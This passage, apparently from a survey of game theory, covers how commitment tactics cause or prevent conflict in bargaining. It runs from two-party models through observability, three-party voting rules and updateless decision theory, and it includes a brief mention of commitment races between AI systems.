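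As the chance of being stuck falls to zero, the outcome in Tatur's model approaches Nash's bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If that chance, q, is 0.02, two similar parties would each demand about 5.1 of the 10 units and reach an impasse once in 2,500 meetings. Weak commitments therefore do little harm in this model, but they still affect the terms of the agreement.

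### When a bigger retreat costs more

In the 2008 model, the size of one party's demand doesn't affect whether the other can retreat. B's attempt to commit fails with the same probability whether A has left him 4 units or none. Many real penalties for retreating depend on how much is conceded. A union leader who promised a large raise may survive falling slightly short of it, but not far short.

Muthoo's *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (1996) assumes known costs of this kind. Each party announces a share and can later accept less, at a cost that rises with the amount it gives up. If the demands are incompatible, the parties settle on the Nash bargaining solution, applied to their payoffs net of these costs. The model has a unique equilibrium, in which none of the pie is wasted and a party's share increases with its marginal cost of conceding.

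If conceding costs A a constant k per unit and B a constant m, A's equilibrium share of the pie is (1 + k)/(2 + k + m). With k = 2 and m = 1, A gets 6 units of a 10-unit pie and B gets 4. Demanding 7 would leave A 1 unit worse off, because her settlement would rise by only a third of a unit and she would have to concede the other two-thirds at a cost of 2 per unit.

Muthoo assumes that a clash ends in a settlement, and this assumption contributes much to an efficient result. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, reports that when Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) replaced Nash's solution with an explicit exchange of offers, the outcome was fully efficient only in the limit as the parties became perfectly patient.

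Dutta's own model removes the guaranteed settlement. After incompatible demands, each party either sticks or accepts the other's offer, as in Crawford's model, and both get nothing if both stick. Unlike in Crawford's model, each party knows both costs from the start, and the costs grow with the size of the concession. Every equilibrium without randomising is still efficient, but there is now a range of them. With costs of 2 and 1 per unit conceded, A can get anything from 5 to 7.5.

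A cannot get 8, because demanding that much would strengthen B's commitment by leaving him too little if he backed down. If B expects an 8/2 split, he could demand 4.5, bringing total demands to 12.5. Backing down would then give him 2 minus a penalty of 2.5, or −0.5, so he prefers an impasse. A would get 5.5 and lose 5 to her penalty, which still leaves her 0.5, so she backs down.

Higher costs narrow the range. If both costs are ten times as large, at 20 and 10 per unit, A gets between 6.45 and 6.77. As the costs grow without limit in the same ratio, the range shrinks to a single division in which A gets exactly twice as much as B. Stronger commitment did a lot of damage in the 2008 model, but here it helps determine which equilibrium the parties will play.

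### When the costs come to light later

A public figure who announces a demand often cannot tell how much they would lose by retreating, though everyone finds out soon afterward. Dutta's 2011 paper gives the example of Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner whose demands for an anti-corruption bill clashed with the government's. At first it was unclear which side the public would take. Once rallies and opinion polls showed strong support for Hazare, he had much more to lose by retreating than the government did, and the government backed down.

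Dutta models such cases by keeping the costs uncertain when the parties make their demands, then revealing both costs before either decides whether to concede. If the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, some equilibria still involve impasse, even when both parties face the same cost, so revealing the costs is not enough to prevent conflict.

The result changes when costs can take any value in a range and each party observes them with a very small error. Suppose A has demanded 8 units, B has demanded 6, and backing down costs either of them 1. A would get 3 by conceding, and B would get 1. Either could concede in equilibrium, but the small error leads them to the risk-dominant outcome, in which A concedes because she has more to lose from an impasse. The smaller demand wins, so each party wants to undercut the other, and they stop only when their demands are compatible. Dutta finds that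 when both always face the same cost, impasse is never an equilibrium.

When the costs are independent of each other and high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution, impasse again disappears and an equal split is an equilibrium. If low costs are more likely than that, impasse may return. This fits the example from Crawford's model, in which A gambled on 6 because B could probably back down at no cost.

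### Commitments that wear off

In all the models so far, the parties have a single chance to bargain. *Tough Negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) lets bargaining go on indefinitely. Commitments last for more than one round but can lapse at random, and an uncommitted party can make a new one. The parties start with incompatible offers and then wait, in a war of attrition, until one commitment lapses and they agree.

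Conflict therefore takes the form of delay. As a rough illustration, suppose each commitment has a 20% chance of lapsing in every round, and the pie shrinks by 5% each round the parties delay. They fail to agree in the first round 64% of the time, the same rate as in the earlier example, but on average delay shrinks the pie by only about 8%. The party that is more patient, less averse to risk or better able to stay committed can expect the larger share. If commitments lapse faster, the split becomes more equal.

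Delay can also disappear. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies parties who take turns making proposals and whose commitments expire at the end of each round. The parties agree at once. Both know whose turn it is to propose, and the proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment. The other party commits to the largest share that the proposer would still rather give than wait another round. Miettinen and Perea add that the waste would return if commitments continued to bind in later rounds. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studies commitments to reject low offers in a laboratory experiment.

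Parties can also reach agreement when they divide a new pie in every period and each division sets a precedent. In Pei's model, two uncommitted parties divide the current pie in the same way as the last one they did not fight over. Committing to half is then worth the cost, because a party that stays flexible may lose the whole pie now and start from a worse position next time. But if both were certain to commit to half, each could save the cost by staying flexible, and the other would then be tempted to demand everything. The parties therefore randomise in the equilibria that Pei constructs, but as they become more patient and the cost shrinks, they commit to half in almost every period.

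Pei's result shows that fair demands are possible but does not guarantee them, because other equilibria of the same game involve frequent conflict. If the fallback division does not depend on what the parties do, they never commit to anything less than the whole pie, just as in a single meeting.

### Rising costs and a single division

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) combines repeated rounds with concession costs that both parties know. In each round, both parties announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each party can stick to its demand or concede, and the cost of conceding rises with the amount given up. If both stick, they try again in the next round, when the same agreement would be worth less to them because they are impatient.

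In each round of any equilibrium, the demands either add up to the whole pie or are incompatible, in which case both parties stick to their demands. Neither party concedes, because a party that expected to concede could have asked for the smaller share from the start and avoided the loss from conceding. So the parties eventually divide the whole pie, possibly after a delay. In some of the equilibria with delay, they open with extreme demands and reduce them over time.

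Dutta then looks at equilibria that are renegotiation-proof, meaning roughly that the parties never reach a point where both would gain by switching to another equilibrium. He thinks this condition suits bargainers who know each other well. In these equilibria the parties agree without delay. As the concession costs rise without limit, the possible divisions shrink to one, the proportional solution that Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977. This solution gives the parties the largest payoffs the pie allows while keeping them in a fixed ratio.

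The ratio of A's share to B's depends on their concession costs and their patience. If payoffs and costs are proportional to the units at stake and the parties are equally patient, it equals the ratio of her concession cost to his. If her cost is twice his, she gets 6.67 units and he gets 3.33. But if a unit in the next round is worth 0.90 to A now and 0.95 to B, she loses twice as much as he does from waiting. This cancels her advantage from the higher concession cost, and they split the pie equally.

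When concession costs are extremely high, neither party will concede in practice, and each round becomes the ordinary division game, which has many equilibria. Dutta selects one of these equilibria by starting with finite costs and letting them grow. The selected split is not necessarily fair, since it favors the party that would find it more painful to back down. It also depends on the model of bargaining. Models in which the parties take turns making offers usually lead to Nash's solution.

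### Which assumptions lead to conflict

The table sets out the main models side by side.

| Model | What determines whether a party retreats | If neither retreats | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford | A cost that each learns privately after the demands | Both get nothing | Some risk of impasse, unavoidable if high costs are unlikely |
| Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008 | Chance | Both get nothing | Conflict with probability q² |
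| Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014 | Chance, in each round | Another round | Delay, then agreement |
| Muthoo | A known cost that rises with the concession | Settlement by Nash's solution | Efficient agreement |
| Dutta, 2011 (costs over a range) | A cost that both learn after the demands | Both get nothing | No impasse if the cost is shared or high costs are common enough |
| Dutta, 2012 | A known cost that rises with the concession | Both get nothing | Efficient agreement |
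| Dutta, 2023 | A known cost that rises with the concession | Another round | Efficient agreement, sometimes after a delay |

The strength of the commitments does not separate the models that predict conflict from those that predict agreement. Conflict reaches 90% in the 2008 model when commitment attempts succeed 95% of the time, yet parties with enormous concession costs agree immediately in the renegotiation-proof equilibria of the 2023 model. Whether an impasse is final also matters little to this distinction. In Dutta's 2012 model, a single failed round destroys the whole pie, and the prediction is still agreement.

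It matters more whether a party weakens its own position by asking for too much. In the 2008 model, B's chance of being free to retreat is 1 − q whatever A demands, so if A tries to commit at all, she may as well demand everything. In Dutta's models with rising costs, a larger demand gives B less reason to give way. His 2011 paper is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it keeps the costs uncertain when the parties make their demands. Impasse still occurs when a party's willingness to retreat does not depend on the demands, but largely disappears when it does.

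The other important assumption is that each party can work out beforehand who would have to yield. When the costs are known, neither has reason to gamble on the other yielding. In Crawford's model and both of Ellingsen and Miettinen's, each party demands too much because the other may turn out to be able, or forced, to yield.

Schelling's signed letters belong with the models of conflict, because a signature binds its author just as firmly to an extreme offer as to a modest one. Public promises are often closer to the models of agreement, since voters or union members can punish a large concession more severely than a small one. Even then, the parties have to agree about the costs of conceding. Suppose A believes that their concession costs are in the ratio 2 to 1, B believes that they are equal, and each expects the other to agree. A asks for 6.67 and B asks for 5, which together exceed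 the 10 units available by 1.67. If the costs are very high, neither will concede that amount, so they lose all 10 units in the 2012 model, while in the 2023 model they lose a round and can try again.

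## Who sees the commitment, who moves first, and how many take part

Most of the models above involve two parties who make their demands simultaneously and then learn exactly what the other demanded. In practice, a commitment can be hard to interpret or slow to verify, one party may choose to wait for the other to move first, and many parties may have to agree.

### When the follower may misread the commitment

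A driver who locks her wheel gains only if the other driver knows it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small chance that the second mover misreads the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C, with the leader's payoff listed first.

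| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader picks C, which gives her 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower then does best with C too, and both get 4. If the follower sees her choice perfectly, he copies it, because that always gives him more. The leader therefore commits to S and gets 5.

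Suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. If he is certain that she will choose S, he treats any signal of C as an error and plays S anyway. She can then switch to C and get 6, so there is no equilibrium in which she chooses S with certainty. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both choose C, just as they would if the follower saw nothing.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. They showed that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome, and offered a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. In the example, the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to come from a real C or a misread S, so the follower is indifferent and can randomise.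 If the follower answers that signal with S about 49% of the time, the leader gets roughly 4.99 from either choice, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists if the signal is right at least 75% of the time. In a third equilibrium, the leader rarely chooses S.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar result for games with more players. It shows that a little noise can eliminate some of the outcomes that perfect observation would allow, but that at least one survives approximately unless the payoffs contain ties. Noise also seems to affect people in the laboratory less than Bagwell's result would suggest. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like his, with signals of different quality, and the behaviour of experienced players did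 not support his prediction.

Noise has a different effect in Chicken. "A straight, B swerves" is already an equilibrium when both drivers choose at once, so it survives if B sometimes misreads A's wheel. But the reverse outcome becomes an equilibrium again. If B is certain that A will swerve, he dismisses a glimpse of a locked wheel as a mistake and goes straight. A knows this, so she swerves. A's lock no longer guarantees that she wins, and the drivers again face the problem of equilibrium selection.

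However, this happens only if B was almost certain beforehand that A would not lock the wheel. If the signal is right 99% of the time and B thought there was even a 1 in 1,000 chance of A locking the wheel, he should swerve when he sees it locked. So a little noise matters mainly when a party's expectations are already close to fixed.

Costly observation can matter as much as noisy observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader's action, both get the same payoffs as if he could not observe it. If the follower is sure what the leader has done, he will not pay to check, and the leader then has no reason to keep to her commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are somewhat error-prone, because the follower then gains something by checking.

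### Claims that are hard to read

In Bagwell's model, noise removes the leader's advantage but does not cause a fight. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, describes how noise can cause one. A claimant takes some amount, and a responder who sees only roughly how much was taken either accepts or contests the claim. If he contests it, both get nothing. One of Wolitzky's examples is China's construction on contested islands in the South China Sea. The United States has to decide whether and when to respond, and it may be unclear whether a given installation is civilian or military. The claimant can also take more than the whole surplus, which would leave a responder who accepts worse off than if he had contested the claim.

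Suppose A claims some or all of a 10-unit pie, and B's reading of her claim has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. In the equilibrium with the least conflict, A claims all 10 units, B accepts if his reading is below about 11.7, and they fight about 4.5% of the time. This rises to about 10% if the standard deviation is 2 units and about 30% if it is 5 units.

B cannot accept every reading, because A would then claim more than 10. A could make B strictly prefer peace by claiming slightly less than 10, but B would not see the difference clearly enough to make this worthwhile for A. Telling B that the claim is modest does not help either, because A would say the same about an excessive one. There are also equilibria in which B always rejects, and these are the only equilibria if B's readings are too inaccurate.

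Repeated dealings reduce the problem only under some conditions. If both parties can see B's reading, B can set a threshold and respond whenever the reading crosses it. A then has a reason to claim less than everything, because both know that permanent conflict may follow if B does not respond. If only B sees the reading, Wolitzky finds that this kind of deterrence fails for a large class of strategies. When a single rejection starts a permanent conflict, the probability that the parties are fighting approaches one over time.

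Wolitzky also considers parties who take turns making claims. In the equilibria he focuses on, each party does better when the other sees her claims precisely and she sees the other's claims poorly. For example, a firm might gain from having skilled lawyers who write clear offers and a chief executive who is too busy to study the replies. Schelling makes a similar point about the correspondent who cannot receive letters. Because each party gains from seeing the other's claims poorly, the parties may not want to improve communication in both directions, even though clearer claims would reduce the risk of conflict.

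### The gap between locking in and being seen

Even a clear commitment can be seen too late to affect the other side's choice. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they see that the other has done the same, and the two demands add up to 120%.

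This is Schelling's exchange of letters with a shorter postal delay. A shorter delay does not remove the danger if the parties also act faster. Suppose each party locks in at a random moment within the same hour, and verification takes six minutes. They clash if they lock in within six minutes of each other, which has a 19% chance of happening. Cutting verification to one minute reduces the chance to about 3%. But if the race leads both parties to lock in during the first five minutes, the chance rises to 36%, even with one-minute verification. The risk depends on how long verification takes relative to the time between the two commitments, and a race shortens that time.

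The risk may not stop them. As with the locked wheels, a party that expects its rival to commit soon may still gain by trying to be first. If A and B each want 6 of the 10 units, locking in is worthwhile for A if she thinks the chance that B already has is below one-third.

A party could add an escape clause to its commitment, demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other party has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni notes that this may not help, because a rival who knows about the clause can demand more and wait for it to take effect. The party then has a reason to prefer the unconditional demand.

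### When the parties choose the timing

Calling one driver the leader assumes that someone has already decided who goes first. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, trace the study of how parties settle this for themselves to Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) and van Damme and Hurkens (1996). These models have two periods in which a party can act, and the parties' choices determine the order of moves.

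In Chicken, for example, each driver either locks her wheel straight in the first period or waits. A driver who waits sees what the other did and then chooses. If both wait, they play ordinary Chicken, where each has an expected payoff of about 2.83 if they randomise.

| | B locks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks** | −10, −10 | 4, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 4 | 2.83, 2.83 |

The choice of timing is itself a game of Chicken, so letting the parties choose who leads does not determine which of them will. In one equilibrium A leads and B follows, in another they swap roles, and in a third each locks early about 10% of the time. In the third, where they fail to coordinate on a leader, the option to commit early makes both worse off. They crash about once in 67 meetings, compared with once in 144 when neither can lock early, and each has an expected payoff of 2.66 instead of 2.83.

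The result is different if the drivers can choose only when to act, not what to do, and each learns the other's timing before acting. A driver who goes second gets 1, while drivers who act simultaneously each expect 2.83. Each would therefore rather act simultaneously than follow, so both act in the first period and nobody leads. On an unmarked road, either driver would rather follow than choose a side simultaneously, because the follower can avoid a collision. In general, if leading is better than acting simultaneously, the parties separate into a leader and a follower only if following is better too. In Chicken, a driver is willing to follow only when the other has already locked the wheel and the alternative is a crash.

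### Giving up some options and keeping others

A party can also commit partially, by ruling out some of its options and keeping the rest. Renou (2009) and Bade and colleagues (2009) studied parties who can do this before a game, when the commitment is sure to hold and the act of committing does not itself lower their payoffs. According to Dutta and Ishii, this work showed that every equilibrium of the original game in which neither party randomises remains a possible outcome, because both parties can commit to their part of it at the same time and neither then gains by doing anything else. In Chicken, A can lock her wheel straight while B locks his to swerve, or the other way round. So being able to make such commitments does not settle which equilibrium the parties should expect.

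Commitments can, however, make better outcomes possible. Suppose each of two partners can cooperate, cheat or quit. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 0. If either quits, both get 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because each would rather cheat. But suppose both first give up the option to cheat and keep the option to quit. Each then prefers cooperating to quitting. If one of them keeps the option to cheat, the other sees this and quits, so the one who kept it gets 1 instead of 3. A partner who had committed to cooperate whatever happened would be unable to quit and would get 0 if the other cheated.

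Dutta and Ishii consider commitments that carry a small cost. Their parties can commit over several rounds and can also give up the ability to commit later. In the stag hunt, if the parties do not randomise over their commitments, the only remaining outcome is that both hunt the stag. A hunter who expected both to hunt hares could commit to the stag, and the other would then join her. If she has not committed, that suggests she already expects both to hunt the stag. Two hunters would not both commit to hares either, because if one had, the other could hunt hares without the cost of committing.

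A small cost had the opposite effect in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model because it discouraged moderate commitments. In the stag hunt, it discourages commitments that would hold both hunters to the worse equilibrium. Dutta and Ishii say their kind of commitment does not necessarily make outcomes more efficient in other games.

### Three parties who must all agree

With more than two parties, the outcome depends heavily on whether everyone must agree. Miettinen and Vanberg compare unanimity with majority rules in a model with repeated rounds. In each round, every party announces the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement binds with the same probability, independently of the others, and everyone sees which ones are binding. One party is then picked at random to propose a division, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, the commitments lapse and a new round begins after a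 delay that leaves everyone worse off. The analysis looks at equilibria in which each party uses the same strategy in every round.

Suppose three parties must agree unanimously on how to divide 9 units, and each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 10%. Under equal treatment, each would commit to 3. If they all do so, they agree at once, regardless of whose commitments hold. A party whose commitment fails will accept 2.7 now if it expects 3 in the next round, so each failure leaves the proposer with an extra 0.3.

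A might demand 3.3 in the hope of getting that 0.3 for herself. If her commitment binds, there are three cases:

- If both of the others are bound, the demands add up to 9.3 and there is no deal, so she gets the equivalent of 2.7 instead of 3.
- If at least one of them is not bound and someone else is proposing, she gets 3.3.
- If at least one of them is not bound and she is proposing, she gets the same as if she had asked for 3, because the spare amount was already hers.

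She could therefore win or lose the same 0.3. If q is the probability that a commitment binds, she loses it with probability q² and wins it with probability ⅔(1 − q²). Her expected gain is positive when q is below √(2/5), or about 63%. Miettinen and Vanberg show that no equilibrium is efficient below that level, even if the parties make different demands.

Above that level, the efficient equilibrium always coexists with an inefficient one, in which every party demands so much that they can agree only if at most one commitment binds. When q is 80%, each demands about 6.1 units, and they reach agreement in only about 10% of rounds. They lose an average of 46% of the pie to delay, so each expects about 1.6 units instead of 3. No party gains by demanding less. For a deal to be possible while one other party is bound to 6.1, A would have to reduce her demand to about 1.45, which is no more than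 she expects from waiting for the next round.

More reliable commitments often made conflict worse in the previous section, but here they also make an efficient equilibrium possible, because a bold demand succeeds only if someone else's commitment fails. Parties still commit to equal shares in this model partly because commitments are free to make. When commitments almost never bind, the inefficiency is small anyway, since parties whose commitments fail agree immediately.

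### Why more parties make unanimity harder

Each additional party adds a commitment that might fail, so a bold demand is more likely to succeed. For n parties, an efficient equilibrium requires each commitment to bind with probability at least ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)). In the inefficient equilibrium, all but one of the commitments must fail before a deal is possible. The table shows both effects.

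| Number of parties | Lowest binding probability that allows an efficient equilibrium | Chance of a deal per round in the most aggressive equilibrium, if commitments bind half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 82% | 19% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% |
| 27 | 97% | about 1 in 5 million |

Some equilibria lie between these extremes. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) is an earlier version in which the proposer is always free of its commitment. In it, even the quickest equilibrium takes longer as the number of parties grows. Having the parties commit one after another barely helps. With three parties, it lowers the binding probability needed for an efficient equilibrium in that version from 50% to about 47% at best.

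Meeting more often might help more. As the time between rounds shrinks, commitments become less likely to fail before the next vote, so parties are no longer tempted to make bold demands, and an efficient equilibrium always exists. The most aggressive equilibrium also remains, and the parties' payoffs in it fall toward zero. Frequent meetings therefore make waste avoidable, but whether it occurs depends on which equilibrium the parties play. The result assumes that parties can renew their commitments before each round, however soon it comes, which Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge may be unrealistic.

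### What being left out does to demands

Under majority rule, a proposal needs only two of the three parties' votes. Suppose each party has committed to accepting no less than 4 of the 9 units. A proposer needs one partner and will choose whichever demands less, so if both of the others demand 4, at least one of them is sometimes left out. That party can ensure it is included by demanding 3.99, which gives the other a reason to demand slightly less still. This undercutting continues until nobody demands more than the 2.7 they would accept without any commitment.

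The parties then agree in the first round. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that the same happens with any number of parties under every rule short of unanimity. This holds even when all but one must agree, because no party can be sure that the others need its consent.

The agreement is efficient but can be very unequal. In the example, the proposer keeps 6.3 units, one partner gets 2.7 and the third party gets nothing. Each expects 3 only because all three are equally likely to be chosen as proposer. Under unanimity, the efficient equilibrium gives each of them close to 3. Unanimity also ensures that every decision is a Pareto improvement on the status quo, whereas a majority may leave those who voted against it worse off. The model leaves out such losses, so it accounts for the delay unanimity causes but not for the value of the protection it provides.

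Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that the European Union might find an all-but-one rule easier to accept than its existing majority rules, since it would only take away a member's power to block a decision alone. They also note that decision-making stalled in the EU and the World Trade Organization after both admitted new members. That fits the model, but a larger membership also brings more varied interests, which could cause delay even without commitments.

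A voting rule can restrain demands only if the others can go ahead without the party that holds out. Two parties dividing 10 units cannot do this, and neither can two drivers heading toward each other. Several armed parties negotiating a peace settlement cannot do it either if any one of them could wreck the settlement. Each of them then has a veto whatever the formal rule, so a party that commits to an extreme demand need not fear that the others will settle without it.

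## When to stop learning and commit

In most of the models above, a party that faces a binding commitment yields or fights, whichever is better for it at that point. Some decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, blame the race on this habit. They argue that an agent with a better decision theory would give its rivals no reason to commit first.

### Refusing to reward a commitment

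Suppose B can lock his wheel before A chooses, and can foresee what she will do if she finds it locked. If she waits until then to decide, she swerves, so B locks it. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that looked best before it received its information. A policy says what to do in each situation that might arise, so if A is updateless, she must consider how B would respond to each policy she might have.

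| A's policy | B's best response | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight only if B swerves | Lock the wheel straight | 1 | 4 |
| Do whatever B does | Swerve | 3 | 3 |
| Go straight whatever B does | Swerve | 4 | 1 |

If A has either of the last two policies, B would get −10 by locking the wheel. When B foresees her policy, B gains nothing by committing first, and A never has to go through with the crash. Her refusal to yield doesn't depend on reputation, so it works even if they meet only once.

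The idea also applies outside contests. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $450 on average. The best-known decision theories therefore recommend committing in advance to pay if you can, but they recommend refusing if you haven't committed and the coin has landed heads. An updateless agent pays even without having committed, because it evaluates the choice as it would have before the toss.

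In Chicken, A gets her highest payoff from a policy of going straight whatever B does, which leaves B with a payoff of 1. So updatelessness protects her from a bully but also gives her a reason to act like one. This works as long as B responds to her policy and she does not respond to his. If both drivers are updateless and each expects the other to adapt, both go straight and crash.

### Two priors, two policies

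As described earlier, Soto replied to Yudkowsky that an updateless agent must still choose how much to let its actions depend on what it learns. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he adds that the agent must make this choice using its prior, the probabilities it assigned to different possibilities beforehand.

In Chicken, A's choice depends on the chance p that her rival won't respond to her policy, perhaps because the rival has already locked the wheel or is stubborn. A policy of always going straight gives A an average of 4 − 14p, the same as locking her wheel without looking, so it beats yielding if p is below about 21%. If both drivers estimate p at 10%, each expects 2.6 from going straight, so both go straight, crash and get −10.

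Agents with different priors can clash too. Suppose A thinks that 90% of rivals will settle for 4 of the 10 units if they foresee a firm demand for 6, and that the rest will insist on 5. She expects 5.4 on average from demanding 6 and 5 from demanding half, so she demands 6. B thinks only half of rivals would settle for 4, so he expects 3 from demanding 6 and demands 5 instead. The demands total 11 and both get nothing. Each could foresee this by watching the other, but both have adopted a policy of not lowering their demands in response, because doing so would invite larger demands. Sharing a prior would not necessarily help, since two agents with A's prior would both demand 6, though two with B's would split the units equally.

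Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises in making that decision. If the agent's procedure for deciding depends on what it has learned about its rival, the rival can exploit that dependence. Otherwise, the agent has still settled the matter from its prior.

Deciding to become updateless is itself a very large commitment. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares it to making "a bunch of commitments all at once", and thinks AI agents would have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. A real agent can't work out every consequence of its beliefs, so it would have to decide how long to think about game theory before fixing its policy. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

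### Which things are safe to learn

One reader of Soto's post suggested a compromise in which an agent ignores what it observes when choosing its policy but fully considers anything it works out by calculation. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it could reason its way to a sensible commitment. It would lose in some situations where a rival exploits the results of its reasoning, but the reader was willing to accept that.

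Soto doubts that observation and calculation separate so cleanly, but his main objection is that other agents may be able to exploit an agent that works out what its rival will do as easily as one that sees it. The compromise would be stable if everyone gave up this kind of exploitation, but each agent would need to be confident that the others had given it up too, so the proposal would replace one equilibrium selection problem with another.

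The two sides also disagree about how much intelligence helps. Yudkowsky expects highly capable agents to reach efficient outcomes. Soto points out that some tasks get harder as the agents doing them improve. A stronger Go program finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be like playing against a copy, because greater ability helps agents find ways both to cooperate and to get a little more for themselves. Soto acknowledges that the comparison doesn't establish which effect is larger. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

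Kokotajlo worries more broadly that no simple algorithm of the kind decision theorists study may do well among many different agents that learn about one another and can make binding commitments. He suggests that most humans might do better there than the best of these algorithms, though he hopes this is wrong. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and is also unsure that a good solution exists, even in principle.

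Kokotajlo suggests less tidy alternatives: an agent might learn norms from the history of human conflict, or have a built-in rule against actions it recognises as giving in to exploitation. The rule would protect it from rivals who demand more only when they expect to gain by it. But a rival may have adopted its own rigid rule for the same reason, and the two rules can then conflict.

He also suggests that an agent could keep studying bargaining in general but put off thinking about what particular rivals might do until it has found a good way to deal with them. This is perhaps the most practical answer to when to stop learning, because the agent doesn't have to stop altogether. Its weakness is that general knowledge is also knowledge about rivals. An agent that understands Chicken already knows why the other driver might lock the wheel, and a rival may count on its knowing this.

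Soto agrees that some kinds of knowledge may prove reliably safe, and that capable agents may notice this before making rash commitments. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) likewise expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can be wrong by giving a possibility the wrong probability or by leaving it out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) deals with the second kind of mistake. An agent that commits early has had little time to think, so it may not have conceived of something important, such as a standard of fairness its rivals hold.

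Their example is a game of Chicken in which B can predict A perfectly. A plans to go straight whatever happens, because she assumes that any rival who foresees this will swerve. It doesn't occur to her that some drivers go straight regardless until she sees B coming straight at her.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probability it would have been right to give such drivers at the outset, had it thought of them, and then follows the policy that would have looked best from that corrected prior. With the payoffs used here, A keeps going if she settles on 10%, because the plan was still worth 2.6 on average. If she settles on 30%, the plan was worth −0.2 on average, so she swerves and gets 1. An agent that updated on what it saw would swerve in both cases, because it can see B going straight.

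So open-mindedness lets A correct an oversight without giving way to every committed rival. But B can exploit it. Suppose B is an ordinary driver who would swerve if he expected A to keep going. He can foresee that seeing him go straight will make her think of stubborn drivers and swerve. He therefore goes straight, and she gets 1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 4.

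Macé and colleagues show that no way of revising policies can both always pick the policy that looks best from the corrected prior and always protect the agent from rivals who exploit its discoveries. If an agent refused to revise whenever a rival might take advantage of the change, A in the example would keep driving at a car that she thinks should have had a 30% prior chance of never swerving. Macé and colleagues prefer to let the agent revise and sometimes be exploited, because A then avoids crashing into stubborn drivers, though she accepts a worse result against ordinary ones.

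They leave open how to set the corrected prior. If A treats every type of driver she can think of as equally likely, she gives stubborn drivers a probability of one-half and swerves. If she instead considers how her rivals came to be the way they are, she may give stubborn drivers a much lower probability and keep going. Two open-minded agents could therefore become aware of the same possibilities and still adopt incompatible policies.

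An open-minded agent may have reasons to stop learning and commit. Staying open could take more computation or lead the agent to beliefs that it now rejects. Rivals may also find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. In that case, an agent could gain by committing before its rivals do, and the commitment race would start again.

For this reason, Soto sees open-mindedness as a way to find partial commitments that look good given current knowledge, and doesn't think it removes the trade-off between learning and bargaining power. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a defender of open-mindedness replied that an agent can close its mind if it has specific evidence that others will punish openness. The defender argued that without such evidence, it would be arbitrary for the agent to assume that openness will hurt it.

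Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, considers a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent is asked to pay repeatedly over a single coin toss. An agent with a frozen prior can keep losing money here, because it always judges from before the toss. It has the same reason to pay the tenth time as the first, although by then it has lost $900 on a coin it knows landed heads.

### The boomerang protocol

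The proposals so far change how an agent reasons. The boomerang protocol instead changes how agents commit, by giving each a last chance to withdraw. In Chicken, this is like a driver throwing her steering wheel out of the window and having it come back a minute later, when she can catch it or let it go.

The protocol needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) or a powerful international body. It works as follows:

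1. A party publishes a commitment, and the system records the time. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the delay ends, the party submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw. The seal is a cryptographic code that hides the decision but lets others check later that the party has not changed it.
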